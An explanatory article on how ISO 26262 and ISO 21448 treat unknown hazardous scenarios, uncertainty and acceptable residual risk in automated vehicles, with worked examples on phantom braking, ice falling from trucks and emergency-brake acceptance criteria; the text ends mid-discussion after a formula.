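# Unknown Hazards in Vehicle Safety Standards and Whether Model Uncertainty Can Be Certified

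## Hazards, risk and safety cases in road vehicle safety

Road vehicle safety standards set out how to find the ways a vehicle could hurt people, reduce them, and show that the remaining danger is tolerable. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most for cars that sense the road and brake or steer by themselves. ISO 26262 covers parts and software that fail, and ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed. This second kind of danger depends on the situation, and nobody can list every situation a car will meet, so a carmaker that wants to sell the car has to make some argument about situations nobody thought of.

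### A brake that works as built

The definitions in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), include the example of a car on a highway whose automatic emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. Nothing in the car has broken, but the software cannot tell this sign from a vehicle.

The Nissan Rogue had a very similar problem. By September 2019 more than 840 drivers had complained that the car braked with nothing in front of it, and Claims Journal (2019) reported 14 crashes and five injuries linked to the problem. Nissan told its dealers in a bulletin, *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019), that the software could misread certain railroad crossings and metal overpasses as obstacles. The campaign covered about 583,000 vehicles. The remedy was an hour of reprogramming, with new parts needed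 only if the reprogramming went wrong.

In *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 347 reports of possible false braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks. Of these, 24 involved a crash and one a fatality. Three versions of one braking system had similar failure rates, while another supplier's system in the same models drew far fewer claims. This pattern is more consistent with a design limitation than with isolated faulty parts.

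In ISO 26262, a *fault* is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail, such as a cracked solder joint or a programming error. A *functional insufficiency* is a gap in the specification, or a limit of performance, that can lead to dangerous behaviour although nothing is broken. ISO's examples include a sensor with too short a range and a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign. The *triggering condition* is the feature of the situation that activates the insufficiency, which for the Rogue was the metal overpass.

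ISO concedes that one could read a functional insufficiency as a kind of systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because they call for different measures. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW justified the release of its first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It objects that having two frameworks duplicates work and leaves gaps in responsibility between them. The distinction is still worth keeping for unknown hazards, even if the paper may be right about the paperwork. An engineer can look for a fault by comparing the product with its specification, whereas an insufficiency may stay hidden until the vehicle meets something that triggers it, such as a particular overpass.

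### Why ISO 26262 starts from a safe function

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, limits the standard to hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. Malfunctioning means departing from the design intent, so the method needs a design intent that engineers already trust. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the system's description requires the vehicle to slow down on bad surfaces, engineers will analyse what happens when it fails to do so. Without that requirement, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and no safety measure follows.

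For older functions the starting point is reasonable. Engineers know well what an airbag should do and when, and ISO leaves airbags and stability control out of ISO 21448 because trusted methods for checking them already exist. Driver assistance stretches the assumption without breaking it, since a human still watches the road. How long that lasts depends on the level of driving automation, a scale that ISO takes from the engineering society SAE:

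| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | User who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
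| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Werling and colleagues give the example of a Level 2 lane-keeping system. A driver cannot control a violent jerk of the steering even with both hands on the wheel, so ISO 26262 calls for its most stringent protection, automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D on a scale from A to D. A simple limiter on steering force provides this protection without needing to interpret the road. The remaining hazard is a gentle drift out of the lane, which the driver can correct. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer might then accept one such failure per 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate in road tests.

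At Level 3 this arrangement no longer works, because the driver may not be watching the road. Safety then depends on the perception system, whose errors can never all be removed. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre. No current system meets it every time. Engineers can lower the rate of misses, but fixing errors one by one would never end, so they have to start arguing about rates.

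### From hazard to safety case

In ISO 26262, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so its definition also covers phantom braking that occurs without a malfunction. *Harm* means physical injury or damage to persons, according to the ISO 26262 definitions compiled in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

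A hazard doesn't always cause harm. If the Rogue brakes for an overpass on an empty road, it frightens the occupants but doesn't injure them. Harm occurs only if another vehicle is close behind and neither driver prevents a collision. Nissan pointed out that pressing the accelerator overrides the brake. The probability of harm depends on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, how much time the car spends in situations where it could cause harm, and how often someone can control the outcome. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) sets out this decomposition in its study of European law.

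Both standards define safety as the absence of *unreasonable risk*, meaning risk that people judge unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no numerical limit, so engineers must turn society's judgment of how much risk is acceptable into criteria they can test against. Koopman and Widen argue that the notion of harm behind this definition is also too narrow. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody showed that any of these cases injured a person, but delaying a fire engine puts people at risk.

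A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, together with the actions and events that lead from one to the next. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which a driving system is specified to work, such as road type, speed and weather. It limits what the maker has to show, but only if the car stays inside it. A human pilot can decide not to take off in a storm, but Koopman and Widen point out that an automated car has to recognise the edge of its own domain and respond safely when a sudden change in the weather takes it outside.

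Much of the perception in such cars is done by *learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. ISO covers them in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800. Learned components make the road sign problem harder, because they contain no written rule for telling signs from cars that a reviewer could read and correct.

The maker gathers all this into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the emergency brake, the top claim might be that false braking is rarer than some agreed rate. The supporting evidence would include test drives, simulations and reports from cars already sold. The weak point is the argument that the signs and bridges in the tests resemble those that customers will drive past. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety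 case even has to define what "safe" means for the product, which Koopman and Widen describe as giving the writer latitude.

### What it means to certify a car

ISO standards are voluntary, and ISO does not certify compliance with them. A company can check its own work or pay an outside assessor to do it. ISO distinguishes an *assessment*, which examines whether a product meets the objectives of ISO 26262, from an *audit*, which examines whether people carried out the process properly. An outside assessor's certificate records that assessor's finding but does not give a company permission to sell a car.

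In Europe that permission comes through *type approval*, which means an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on the market. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems, and a 2022 EU regulation covers Level 4. New UN rules followed in 2026. Nolte and colleagues report that the two older texts both require manufacturers to document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk. Both also use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for unreasonable risk.

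A voluntary standard gains legal weight when a regulation cites it, but regulators can cite the wrong one. German rules for automated vehicles require a car at an intersection to stay more than three seconds away from a possible collision. A manufacturer that wants to deviate must carry out a state-of-the-art safety evaluation, and the rules presume that following ISO 26262 is enough. Nolte and colleagues object that a car that plans its turns too tightly has a functional insufficiency, which belongs under ISO 21448, rather than a fault in the sense of ISO 26262. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the German rule without examining the danger it addresses.

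The United States uses *self-certification*, in which manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Koopman and Widen characterise these standards as specific tests of specific features, mostly for conventional cars. NHTSA acts afterwards, if it finds that a vehicle does not comply or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. One federal standard will require automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and asked for data on false braking.

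The Nissan Rogue shows how much the treatment of a problem depends on who judges it. In the United States, Nissan handled the car's unintended braking as a service campaign and told dealers that it was not a safety recall. In Canada, the company recalled 90,792 vehicles over the problem, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Nissan Canada recalls 90,000 Rogues over unintended braking*. The Center, an American consumer group, had complained that Nissan was treating a safety problem as a service matter.

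In all these systems, a certifier vouches that stated evidence meets a stated requirement, not that the car will never hurt anyone. Certifying a model's estimate of its own uncertainty would likewise need a requirement for the estimate to meet and evidence that it does.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Engineers call uncertainty that lies in the world *aleatoric*. A pedestrian may step into the lane, for example, and no amount of data makes that less likely. *Epistemic* uncertainty lies in one's model of the world, and data can reduce it. Just after a car starts, its computer has only a rough value for the diameter of the wheels, which it needs to calculate speed. After a few measurements, the value is much more accurate.

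Werling and colleagues show how far one can get with both. Three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Nobody should conclude that the best sensor never fails, so each estimate is the number of misses plus one, divided by 1,002. That gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

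p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. To reach the same figure by testing the whole car as a sealed box, BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data. The saving rests on independence, which the example assumes and does not test. Fog that blinds the camera and the lidar together would undo much of it.

The miss rates here are *known unknowns*. The engineers lack the exact values but know which values they lack. An *unknown unknown* is something missing from the model altogether, so nobody knows to ask about it. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call the resulting uncertainty *ontological*. Their example is a camera whose developers expected only cars and pedestrians. Suppose 60% of the objects on the road are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The camera overlooks 4.5% of the cars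 and pedestrians but 70% of everything else. Overlooked cars and pedestrians then make up about 4% of all encounters and other overlooked objects make up 7%, so the rarest group accounts for most of the misses.

Gansch and Adee chose these numbers for illustration (their row for unknown objects adds up to 0.9 instead of 1, which does not change the comparison). The 10% matters most, and the developers cannot estimate it from data that they have sorted into cars and pedestrians. More footage of the same kind would make the 4.5% more precise but leave the 10% a guess. Werling and colleagues consider the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty unimportant in the end, since both feed into one risk estimate. Ontological uncertainty is hard to include in that estimate, because a probability can only be assigned to something that has been specified.

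ISO 21448 addresses the same difficulty at the level of scenarios, which it divides into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The difficulty lies with the *unknown hazardous scenarios*, where the system would behave dangerously but which its developers have not identified. Before releasing a car, the maker has to argue that these scenarios are rare enough. The first of the subject's two recurring questions is how anyone can argue this about scenarios nobody has listed.

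The second question is whether the car can help. Many learned components can attach to each output an *uncertainty estimate*, a number or set that shows how far the output may be wrong. The car produces these estimates as it drives, including when it meets a strange object. If the estimated uncertainty reliably rose in such cases, the car could slow down, and the safety case could rely on that response. Gansch and Adee list such components among the ways of tolerating uncertainty, but they expect tolerance to help little against unknown unknowns, because developers can build into a system only what they know. Whether an uncertainty estimate can still serve as evidence in a safety case depends on what it measures and how it behaves when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

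## How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into known and unknown

ISO numbers the four areas of scenarios as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

For a car that drives itself on the motorway, following a truck on a dry, cloudy day belongs in area 1 once engineers have tested it and the car behaves well. Following the same truck into low sun belongs in area 2 if they know that the camera can't detect the truck there. Area 4 holds scenarios that nobody considered but that the car would handle safely, such as following a truck loaded with carousel horses. Area 3 holds the unknown hazardous scenarios.

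Developers try to shrink area 2 by changing the system, and area 3 by searching for scenarios and dealing with what they find. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard as requiring developers to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly, and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the explicit treatment of unknown and unsafe scenarios the original part of the method.

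### Ice on the roof of a truck

In winter, sheets of ice can slide off the roof of a truck and hit the car behind. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, use this case to follow the causal chain in the standard from one end to the other. (SOTIF is the usual abbreviation for "safety of the intended functionality".)

The triggering condition is ice on the truck ahead. It activates a functional insufficiency, the sensors' limited ability to observe another vehicle's load. The resulting *hazardous behaviour* is an omission, since the car does not increase its normal following distance. The hazard is a gap too short for safety if ice comes off the truck's roof. When the ice starts to fall, the hazard becomes a *hazardous event*, and if the ice hits the car and injures someone, there is harm.

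The same scene contains another chain, in which the triggering condition is the falling ice and the insufficiency is a badly specified evasive manoeuvre. The car swerves and endangers a vehicle in the next lane, or it skids. Fixing only the following distance does not remove this chain. Putze and colleagues also complain that ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although most of the other terms depend on it.

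Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that the chain also has a time dimension. If an object detector misses a stopped car in a single camera frame, the vehicle can still brake a moment later. If it keeps missing the car during the approach, there will be a crash. The danger then comes from a pattern of errors, and the triggering condition may be a combination, such as bad weather and an unusual-looking obstacle.

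Suppose that a developer in a warm country has never thought about ice on trucks. The scenario sits in area 3. When a test driver in the mountains sees a sheet of ice from a truck shatter on the road ahead and reports it, the scenario moves to area 2. The car is as dangerous as before, but the developer can now do something about it. ISO (2022) lists measures such as modifying the system, restricting the function and handing control to someone else. The developer might lengthen the gap behind trucks in frost, or switch the function off on such days. If the longer gap works, the scenario moves to area 1. If it only makes an impact less likely, the scenario stays in area 2 and the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Other drivers will also cut into a longer gap more often, which creates new situations that need testing.

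### Clauses 5 to 13 as a loop

Work under the standard therefore runs in a loop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop clause by clause.

In clause 5 the developer specifies the system and its operational design domain. In clause 6 the developer looks for dangerous behaviours and assesses the hazards that follow from each. The developer drops a behaviour if, for every one of its hazards, the people involved can generally control the situation or it is harmless anyway. This assessment does not consider how often the situation occurs. For the remaining behaviours, the developer sets acceptance criteria, which define what counts as no unreasonable risk.

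Under clause 7, the developer searches for causes, namely functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. If the result looks unacceptable, the developer modifies the function under clause 8 and returns to clause 5. Otherwise, the developer plans the tests under clause 9, runs them under clauses 10 and 11, and reviews the whole argument under clause 12. That review ends in a recommendation for or against release. Clause 13 covers the period after sale, when field reports can lead the developer to reopen all of the earlier work.

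Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Engineers test the sensors, planning software and actuators, then the integrated system, in situations they have already identified. The remaining risk is acceptable if the probability of the known hazardous scenarios meets the validation targets. Reichenbächer and colleagues observe that this requires knowing how often these scenarios occur. In the ice example, that is how often trucks shed ice in front of a following car. The developer must also allow for dependence between the trigger and the rest of the scene. The frost that puts ice on the truck also makes the road slippery, so multiplying the probabilities of falling ice and a slippery road as if they were independent would underestimate the risk.

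Clause 11 requires the developer to show, without a list of scenarios to work through, that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". The tests as a whole must also cover the possible scenarios representatively, which is a strange requirement when nobody knows their full range. ISO suggests varying the parameters of scenarios systematically or at random, exploring real roads, and running long tests with a fleet. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) count 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*. They find no measure of how many hazardous scenarios are left or how probable they are, so a developer could use all 16 methods and still not know when to stop testing.

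Putze and colleagues note that ISO 21448 uses "shall", the word for a requirement, only in the short list of objectives that opens each clause, and that clauses 6, 7 and 9 never require anyone to quantify risk. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, an industry association's summary based on an earlier committee draft, reports a lack of guidance on combining simulation with proving-ground and road tests. Koopman and Widen see an underlying assumption that developers can write a complete enough specification before the car goes on sale. Some of this may change in the second edition, which had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026.

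### How developers search

Engineers can begin a hazard analysis by studying the system, without road testing. In one long-established method, they take an intended behaviour, such as braking for a stationary vehicle, and apply the guide words "no", "more" and "less" to identify deviations such as not braking, braking too hard or braking too little. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands in a control system and asks when each would be unsafe. ISO 21448 includes a worked example of STPA in an annex, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) adapts the method to the standard's terms. Engineers can use this kind of analysis to identify a dangerous behaviour, such as following too closely, even if they don't know about ice on trucks. The analysis is weaker at identifying triggers, because engineers still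 have to think of conditions such as the ice themselves.

Combinatorial testing splits scenarios into building blocks (road layouts, signs, roadworks, other road users, weather) and combines them systematically. It is good at finding combinations that no engineer would have written down, but it cannot add a block that was left out. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on scenario generation, published before 2023, and found that none of the automated approaches covered everything a real operational design domain would probably need. The missing items included gravel, motorbikes, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, and snow.

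In a simulation search, a program changes a scenario step by step to make it harder for the car, for instance by shrinking the space it has left to drive in. Because the search reacts to the particular system under test, it is the most direct way to find that system's weak spots. However, it can get stuck around one bad case and miss others. It may also produce implausible scenarios, such as a pedestrian who appears from nowhere at 40 km/h, whom any car would hit. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls the balance between exposing failures and staying physically plausible the central challenge.

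*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a recent version, in which an AI system generates the scenarios and a simulator runs them. Whenever the vehicle violates a safety boundary, the software labels the scenario as area 3. This label overstates how unknown the scenarios are, because the layouts use a fixed set of symbols and positions, so the search finds new arrangements of things its designers had already listed.

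Exploratory driving can expose test cars to scenarios that nobody has put in a database, such as a truck carrying ice. But the cars meet scenarios at their natural frequency, so they find the common ones early and may need to drive enormous distances to find the rare ones. They can also miss a hazard they encounter. If a car follows an icy truck too closely and no ice falls, the log records an uneventful trip.

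Customers' cars cover far more distance, but limits on storage, bandwidth and data protection prevent them from transmitting all their data. Reichenbächer and colleagues, who work at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, therefore want to compress each drive before transmission. Their method assigns each nearby vehicle one lateral action, such as a lane change, and one longitudinal action, such as braking, at any moment, and describes the movement with a curve. With enough such data, one could estimate how often drivers cut in and then brake. The compression would probably omit a sheet of ice, because ice is not a vehicle and performs no manoeuvre.

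Filters based on near-collisions avoid part of this problem, but *SinD 2.0* (2026), which presents drone recordings of intersections, reports that such filters reveal little about what triggered a conflict. For cars in use, ISO suggests recording every emergency reaction and every unexpected takeover by the driver. These recordings would capture the ice even without a label for it, provided that the car or the driver reacted.

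Birkemeyer and colleagues concluded that no existing technique could both represent the operational domain and provoke dangerous behaviour, as the standard requires, and recommended combining techniques. That seems right, because "unknown" covers several kinds of ignorance.

### What counts as unknown

The developers may not have listed ice at all. They may have listed both ice and trucks but never tested them together. Or they may have tested icy trucks many times without discovering that their detector misses clear ice against a grey sky. In that last case, the scenario looks familiar, but the developers don't know about a flaw in the car. Under ISO's definitions, an insufficiency can itself be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life. Developers have the best hope of finding an unlisted condition by driving on real roads, an untried combination by combinatorial testing, and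 an undiscovered flaw by a search aimed at the particular system. A single label for all three cases does not show which of these searches a developer has neglected.

Each manufacturer has its own database, so a scenario that one company has known about for years may be unknown to another. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car, so a software update can move it from one area to another.

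ISO 21448 draws the four areas as surfaces whose size represents the number of scenarios, and states that size does not represent risk. A large reduction in an area's size can therefore bring only a small reduction in risk. Suppose that area 3 contains 100 equally severe scenarios. Ninety of them each occur once in 100 million kilometres, and ten each occur once in a million, so together they occur 10.9 times per million kilometres. If the developer finds and removes the ninety rare ones, area 3 shrinks by 90%, but the rate falls only to 10, a reduction of about 8%. A simulation search can easily produce this result, because nothing in it favours common scenarios. Safety depends on how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario of a type nobody has seen, and on how bad the outcome would be. That likelihood is related to what statisticians call the missing mass.

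Even the count of 100 is arbitrary, because it depends on how finely one describes a scenario. Birkemeyer and colleagues give the example of a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Described in words, this is one scenario, but it becomes 41 × 5 = 205 scenarios in steps of 1 km/h and 401 × 41 = 16,441 in steps of 0.1 km/h. If the description is coarse enough, every scenario soon counts as known, while a fine enough description makes every drive new and leaves the known areas almost empty. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes scoring recorded drives by how well they cover 21 driving behaviours and the conditions around them. If those conditions don't include what lies on a truck's roof, a fleet could reach full coverage without encountering a truck with ice on its roof.

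The level of detail is sensible if the car's behaviour hardly changes between neighbouring cases. If the car stops for the pedestrian at 40 km/h and at 41 km/h, one would expect it to stop at 40.5 km/h. Engineers can check this from the formula if they wrote the braking rule themselves, but they can only test more points if the component is learned.

### A planner that learned to drive

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who work at NVIDIA, show in *When and How Severely* how awkward this sorting gets. They tested Alpamayo R1, a learned driving model with 10 billion parameters. It takes in camera images and produces a planned path of 64 points and an explanation in words, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead". They disturbed each of 1,996 recorded clips of real driving in eight ways, using four strengths of random pixel noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening,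 which gave 15,968 disturbed runs.

They then looked for the strongest noise at which the average error of the path stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. This limit was a noise level of 50 over all clips, and higher for some situations. For the runs in which the explanation changed, they also defined six bands by how far the path moved and treated the top two as severe. The table leaves out a situation with only seven clips, and its fourth column is calculated from their counts.

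| Situation | Clips | Noise limit (70 was the highest tested) | Disturbed runs with a changed explanation | Severe shifts among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 26% | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 40% | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 28% | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 25% | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 36% | 8.8% |

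The model tolerated the most noise in some of the situations where its failures were worst. At a stop signal, a changed decision can make the vehicle drive on instead of stopping, whereas in lane keeping it usually causes only a small drift. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore want the description of the operational design domain to include a noise limit and a share of severe failures for each situation.

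The severity result is better supported than the separate noise limits. About 71 of 602 changed runs at stop signals were severe, against 13 of 450 in lane keeping. When the researchers resampled their clips, the limit of 70 for stop signals held in only 56% of the resamples, and the limit for intersections held in 58%. The overall limit is also a close call, since the average error on the classified clips at noise level 70 was 2.214 metres, against a budget of 2.209. The model changed its explanation more often at intersections than in lane keeping, which fits poorly with the researchers' reasoning that traffic lights and crossing cars stand out well enough for failures to be rare.

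They also acknowledge that they tested only one model on one dataset, chose the 15% budget themselves, and measured shifts in a planned path, not collisions. They offer the work as exploration, not as a way to show compliance, because automotive standards do not yet cover such models.

Nothing in this experiment was unknown in the everyday sense, since the researchers had the clips, had labelled most of them and had added the noise themselves. They still could not have said beforehand which combinations of clip and noise were hazardous. The hazard depended on the amount of noise, and the amount that mattered varied with the manoeuvre. How complicated the scene looked did not help predict the hazard either. An engineer who lists "sensor noise, up to 50" as a known and acceptable condition therefore puts very different situations into one of the four areas.

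Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty comes from the open world and would remain whether or not the car's software was learned. In their example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The specification mentions pedestrians and parked vehicles, but not the hidden space between the vehicles, so the car drives too fast to stop. Hand-written software built to that specification would make the same mistake. Both kinds of software would also mishandle the ice if nobody had thought of it.

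The case is hypothetical, and it was bound to favour their view because it starts from a gap in the specification. The noise experiment tends to support the opposite view. Unlisted conditions come mostly from the outside world, and learning adds mostly to the undiscovered flaws, though nobody has measured the proportions. Learning adds these flaws because small changes in the input can greatly change the output, and engineers can't tell where this will happen by inspecting the model.

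Fixing a learned model is also different, because there is no written rule to correct. Nolte and colleagues respond to the case of the parked vehicles by requiring that the training data contain labelled examples of hidden areas. After retraining, the engineers have to test the model again to find out whether it has learned to slow down and what else has changed.

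## How the acceptable level of remaining risk is set

Searching and retraining never bring the risk to zero, so a developer has to decide how much may remain and state it in an acceptance criterion. A *validation target* is the test result the developer accepts as showing that the car meets this criterion. ISO gives one accident per X kilometres as an example of a criterion and Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour as an example of a target, but doesn't specify X or Y.

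A criterion can be a comparison instead of a rate. If a lane-keeping assistant sometimes tugs at the steering when it shouldn't, ISO suggests comparing the tug with a gust of side wind, which drivers already cope with. This comparison works while an attentive driver holds the wheel. Without one, the developer usually needs a number and a reason for choosing it.

### Four rationales

ISO 21448 lists four rationales for setting the acceptable level of remaining risk. Betschinske and colleagues point out that each needs a benchmark to compare the new risk with. The only other proposal they know of is "effectively no fleet incidents".

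*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) weighs the risk against the cost of reducing it further. According to *Is it safe enough?* (2014), a conference paper on railways, a safety measure should usually not cost more than the improvement is worth. Suppose a second radar prevents one death for every 100,000 cars that carry it. At €20 per car, preventing a death costs €2 million, and at €50 it costs €5 million. If society values preventing a death at €3 million, the maker has to fit the radar at €20 but may leave it out at €50. The acceptable risk therefore falls when radars get cheaper. Engineers normally apply this test to risks that Hatch's *Risk acceptance criteria for railway* (2022) describes as tolerable, meaning that society can live with them but wants them monitored and, if possible, reduced.

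The criterion *at least as good as existing systems* is usually called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*. The limit it sets depends on which existing system is used for comparison. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles for US roads and 0.025 for commercial aviation between 2010 and 2015. It uses aviation as its target, which makes the limit roughly 47 times stricter than one based on US roads. The developer of an emergency brake would more likely start from the criterion for an established brake of the same kind.

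*Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) limits the risk to each individual, according to the trade journal Global Railway Review. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, which in rich countries is children between about 5 and 15. Railway engineers put that rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. They let a new technical system add at most a twentieth of it, 10⁻⁵, because everyone lives with many such systems at once. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, puts deaths on US roads at about 40,000 a year, or roughly 12 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with the one per 100,000 that MEM would allow.

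A 2017 report by a German government ethics commission made the term *positive risk balance* prominent. Under its second rule, authorities should not license automated driving unless it promises less harm than human driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives road death rates of one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. An automated car that killed one person per 100 million miles would therefore pass this test in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

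The commission did not say how much safer the car must be. Koopman and Widen trace the popular answer of 10% to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves. They also cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which suggested that a four- to fivefold improvement might be tolerable but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes reducing the rate from 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour of driving to 10⁻⁹, and presents this thousandfold reduction as a reasonable assumption about what society will accept from machines.

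These limits use different units. One is a death rate per mile, another is a yearly risk per person, and a third depends on the price of a radar. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that this variety makes it hard to compare a system's remaining risk with the risk that society accepts.

### From rear-end collisions to false brakings

An annex to ISO 21448 includes an example calculation for an automatic emergency brake, and Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct it. The brake is meant to prevent rear-end collisions, but false braking can also lead to them. Human drivers already cause such collisions, so the annex uses the rate at which they do as the benchmark. Betschinske and colleagues read this as a form of positive risk balance.

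The following round figures are for illustration only. Suppose that drivers in a large market cover 7 × 10¹¹ km a year and have 350,000 rear-end collisions:

7 × 10¹¹ km ÷ 350,000 = 2 × 10⁶ km per collision

The acceptance criterion is then at most one collision per 2 million km, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per km. To keep the limit conservative, the annex recommends a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the number of collisions. The developer can tighten the limit further with a safety factor. Another factor corrects for collisions that followed justified braking but are included in the statistics.

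The simplest way to use this limit is to count every false braking as if it were a collision. That is stricter than necessary, because most false brakings hurt nobody. The annex therefore also shows how to turn the limit on harm, A, into a limit on the behaviour, R:

A = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

Here exposure means that another car is close behind, lack of control that nobody then avoids the collision, and severity that the outcome is bad enough to count as the harm in question. Take 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the three probabilities:

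R = 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 × 1) = 10⁻⁵ per km

The car may now brake falsely once per 100,000 km, 20 times as often as before. Test cars then have to drive only a twentieth of the distance to show that the car meets the limit, so a developer has a strong motive to do the division.

It also leaves no safety margin. If every car in the market braked falsely at exactly this rate, there would be 7 million false brakings a year and 350,000 resulting collisions, as many as human drivers cause now. The brake would have to prevent every existing collision just to keep the total the same. Betschinske and colleagues point out that emergency brakes typically don't, and suggest another factor to account for this. If the brake prevents 40% of existing collisions, the limit on harm has to fall to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per km and the limit on false braking to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per km.

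### When the factors are wrong

The annex treats the three probabilities as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that they depend on the system. Suppose the 0.1 probability that another car follows closely comes from ordinary traffic, but this brake misreads overpasses on busy motorways, where another car follows closely 40% of the time. A car that keeps exactly to its limit of 10⁻⁵ false brakings per km then causes 2 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per km, which is four times what the criterion allows, and counting false brakings would not reveal the excess.

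The problem grows with automation, because the system then chooses the route, the lane and the gap. In the example of ice falling off a truck, Putze and colleagues observe that a truck is more likely to be in front if the system works only in traffic jams, or if it prefers motorways. Each probability therefore needs its own evidence for the system in question, or at least a reason why older data are good enough. Betschinske and colleagues see the same difficulty when developers split up the causes of a hazardous behaviour. They know of no established way to adjust probabilities taken from earlier systems, and they note that the calculation ignores how uncertain each factor is. If two factors were really 0.2 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.5, the collision rate would again be four times the limit.

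The factors also depend on one another. Harder braking, for example, gives the driver behind less time to react and makes the impact worse. Putze and colleagues therefore want the probability of a severe outcome to depend on all the steps that led to it, whereas in the annex it depends only on the step before.

Finally, the annex assumes that a single behaviour causes the harm. A car might also get hit from behind because it cuts into a lane and then slows down. If the developer gives each of these two behaviours the full allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the car may cause twice as many collisions as the criterion permits. Putze and colleagues propose adding up all the chains that lead to the same harm H:

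P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

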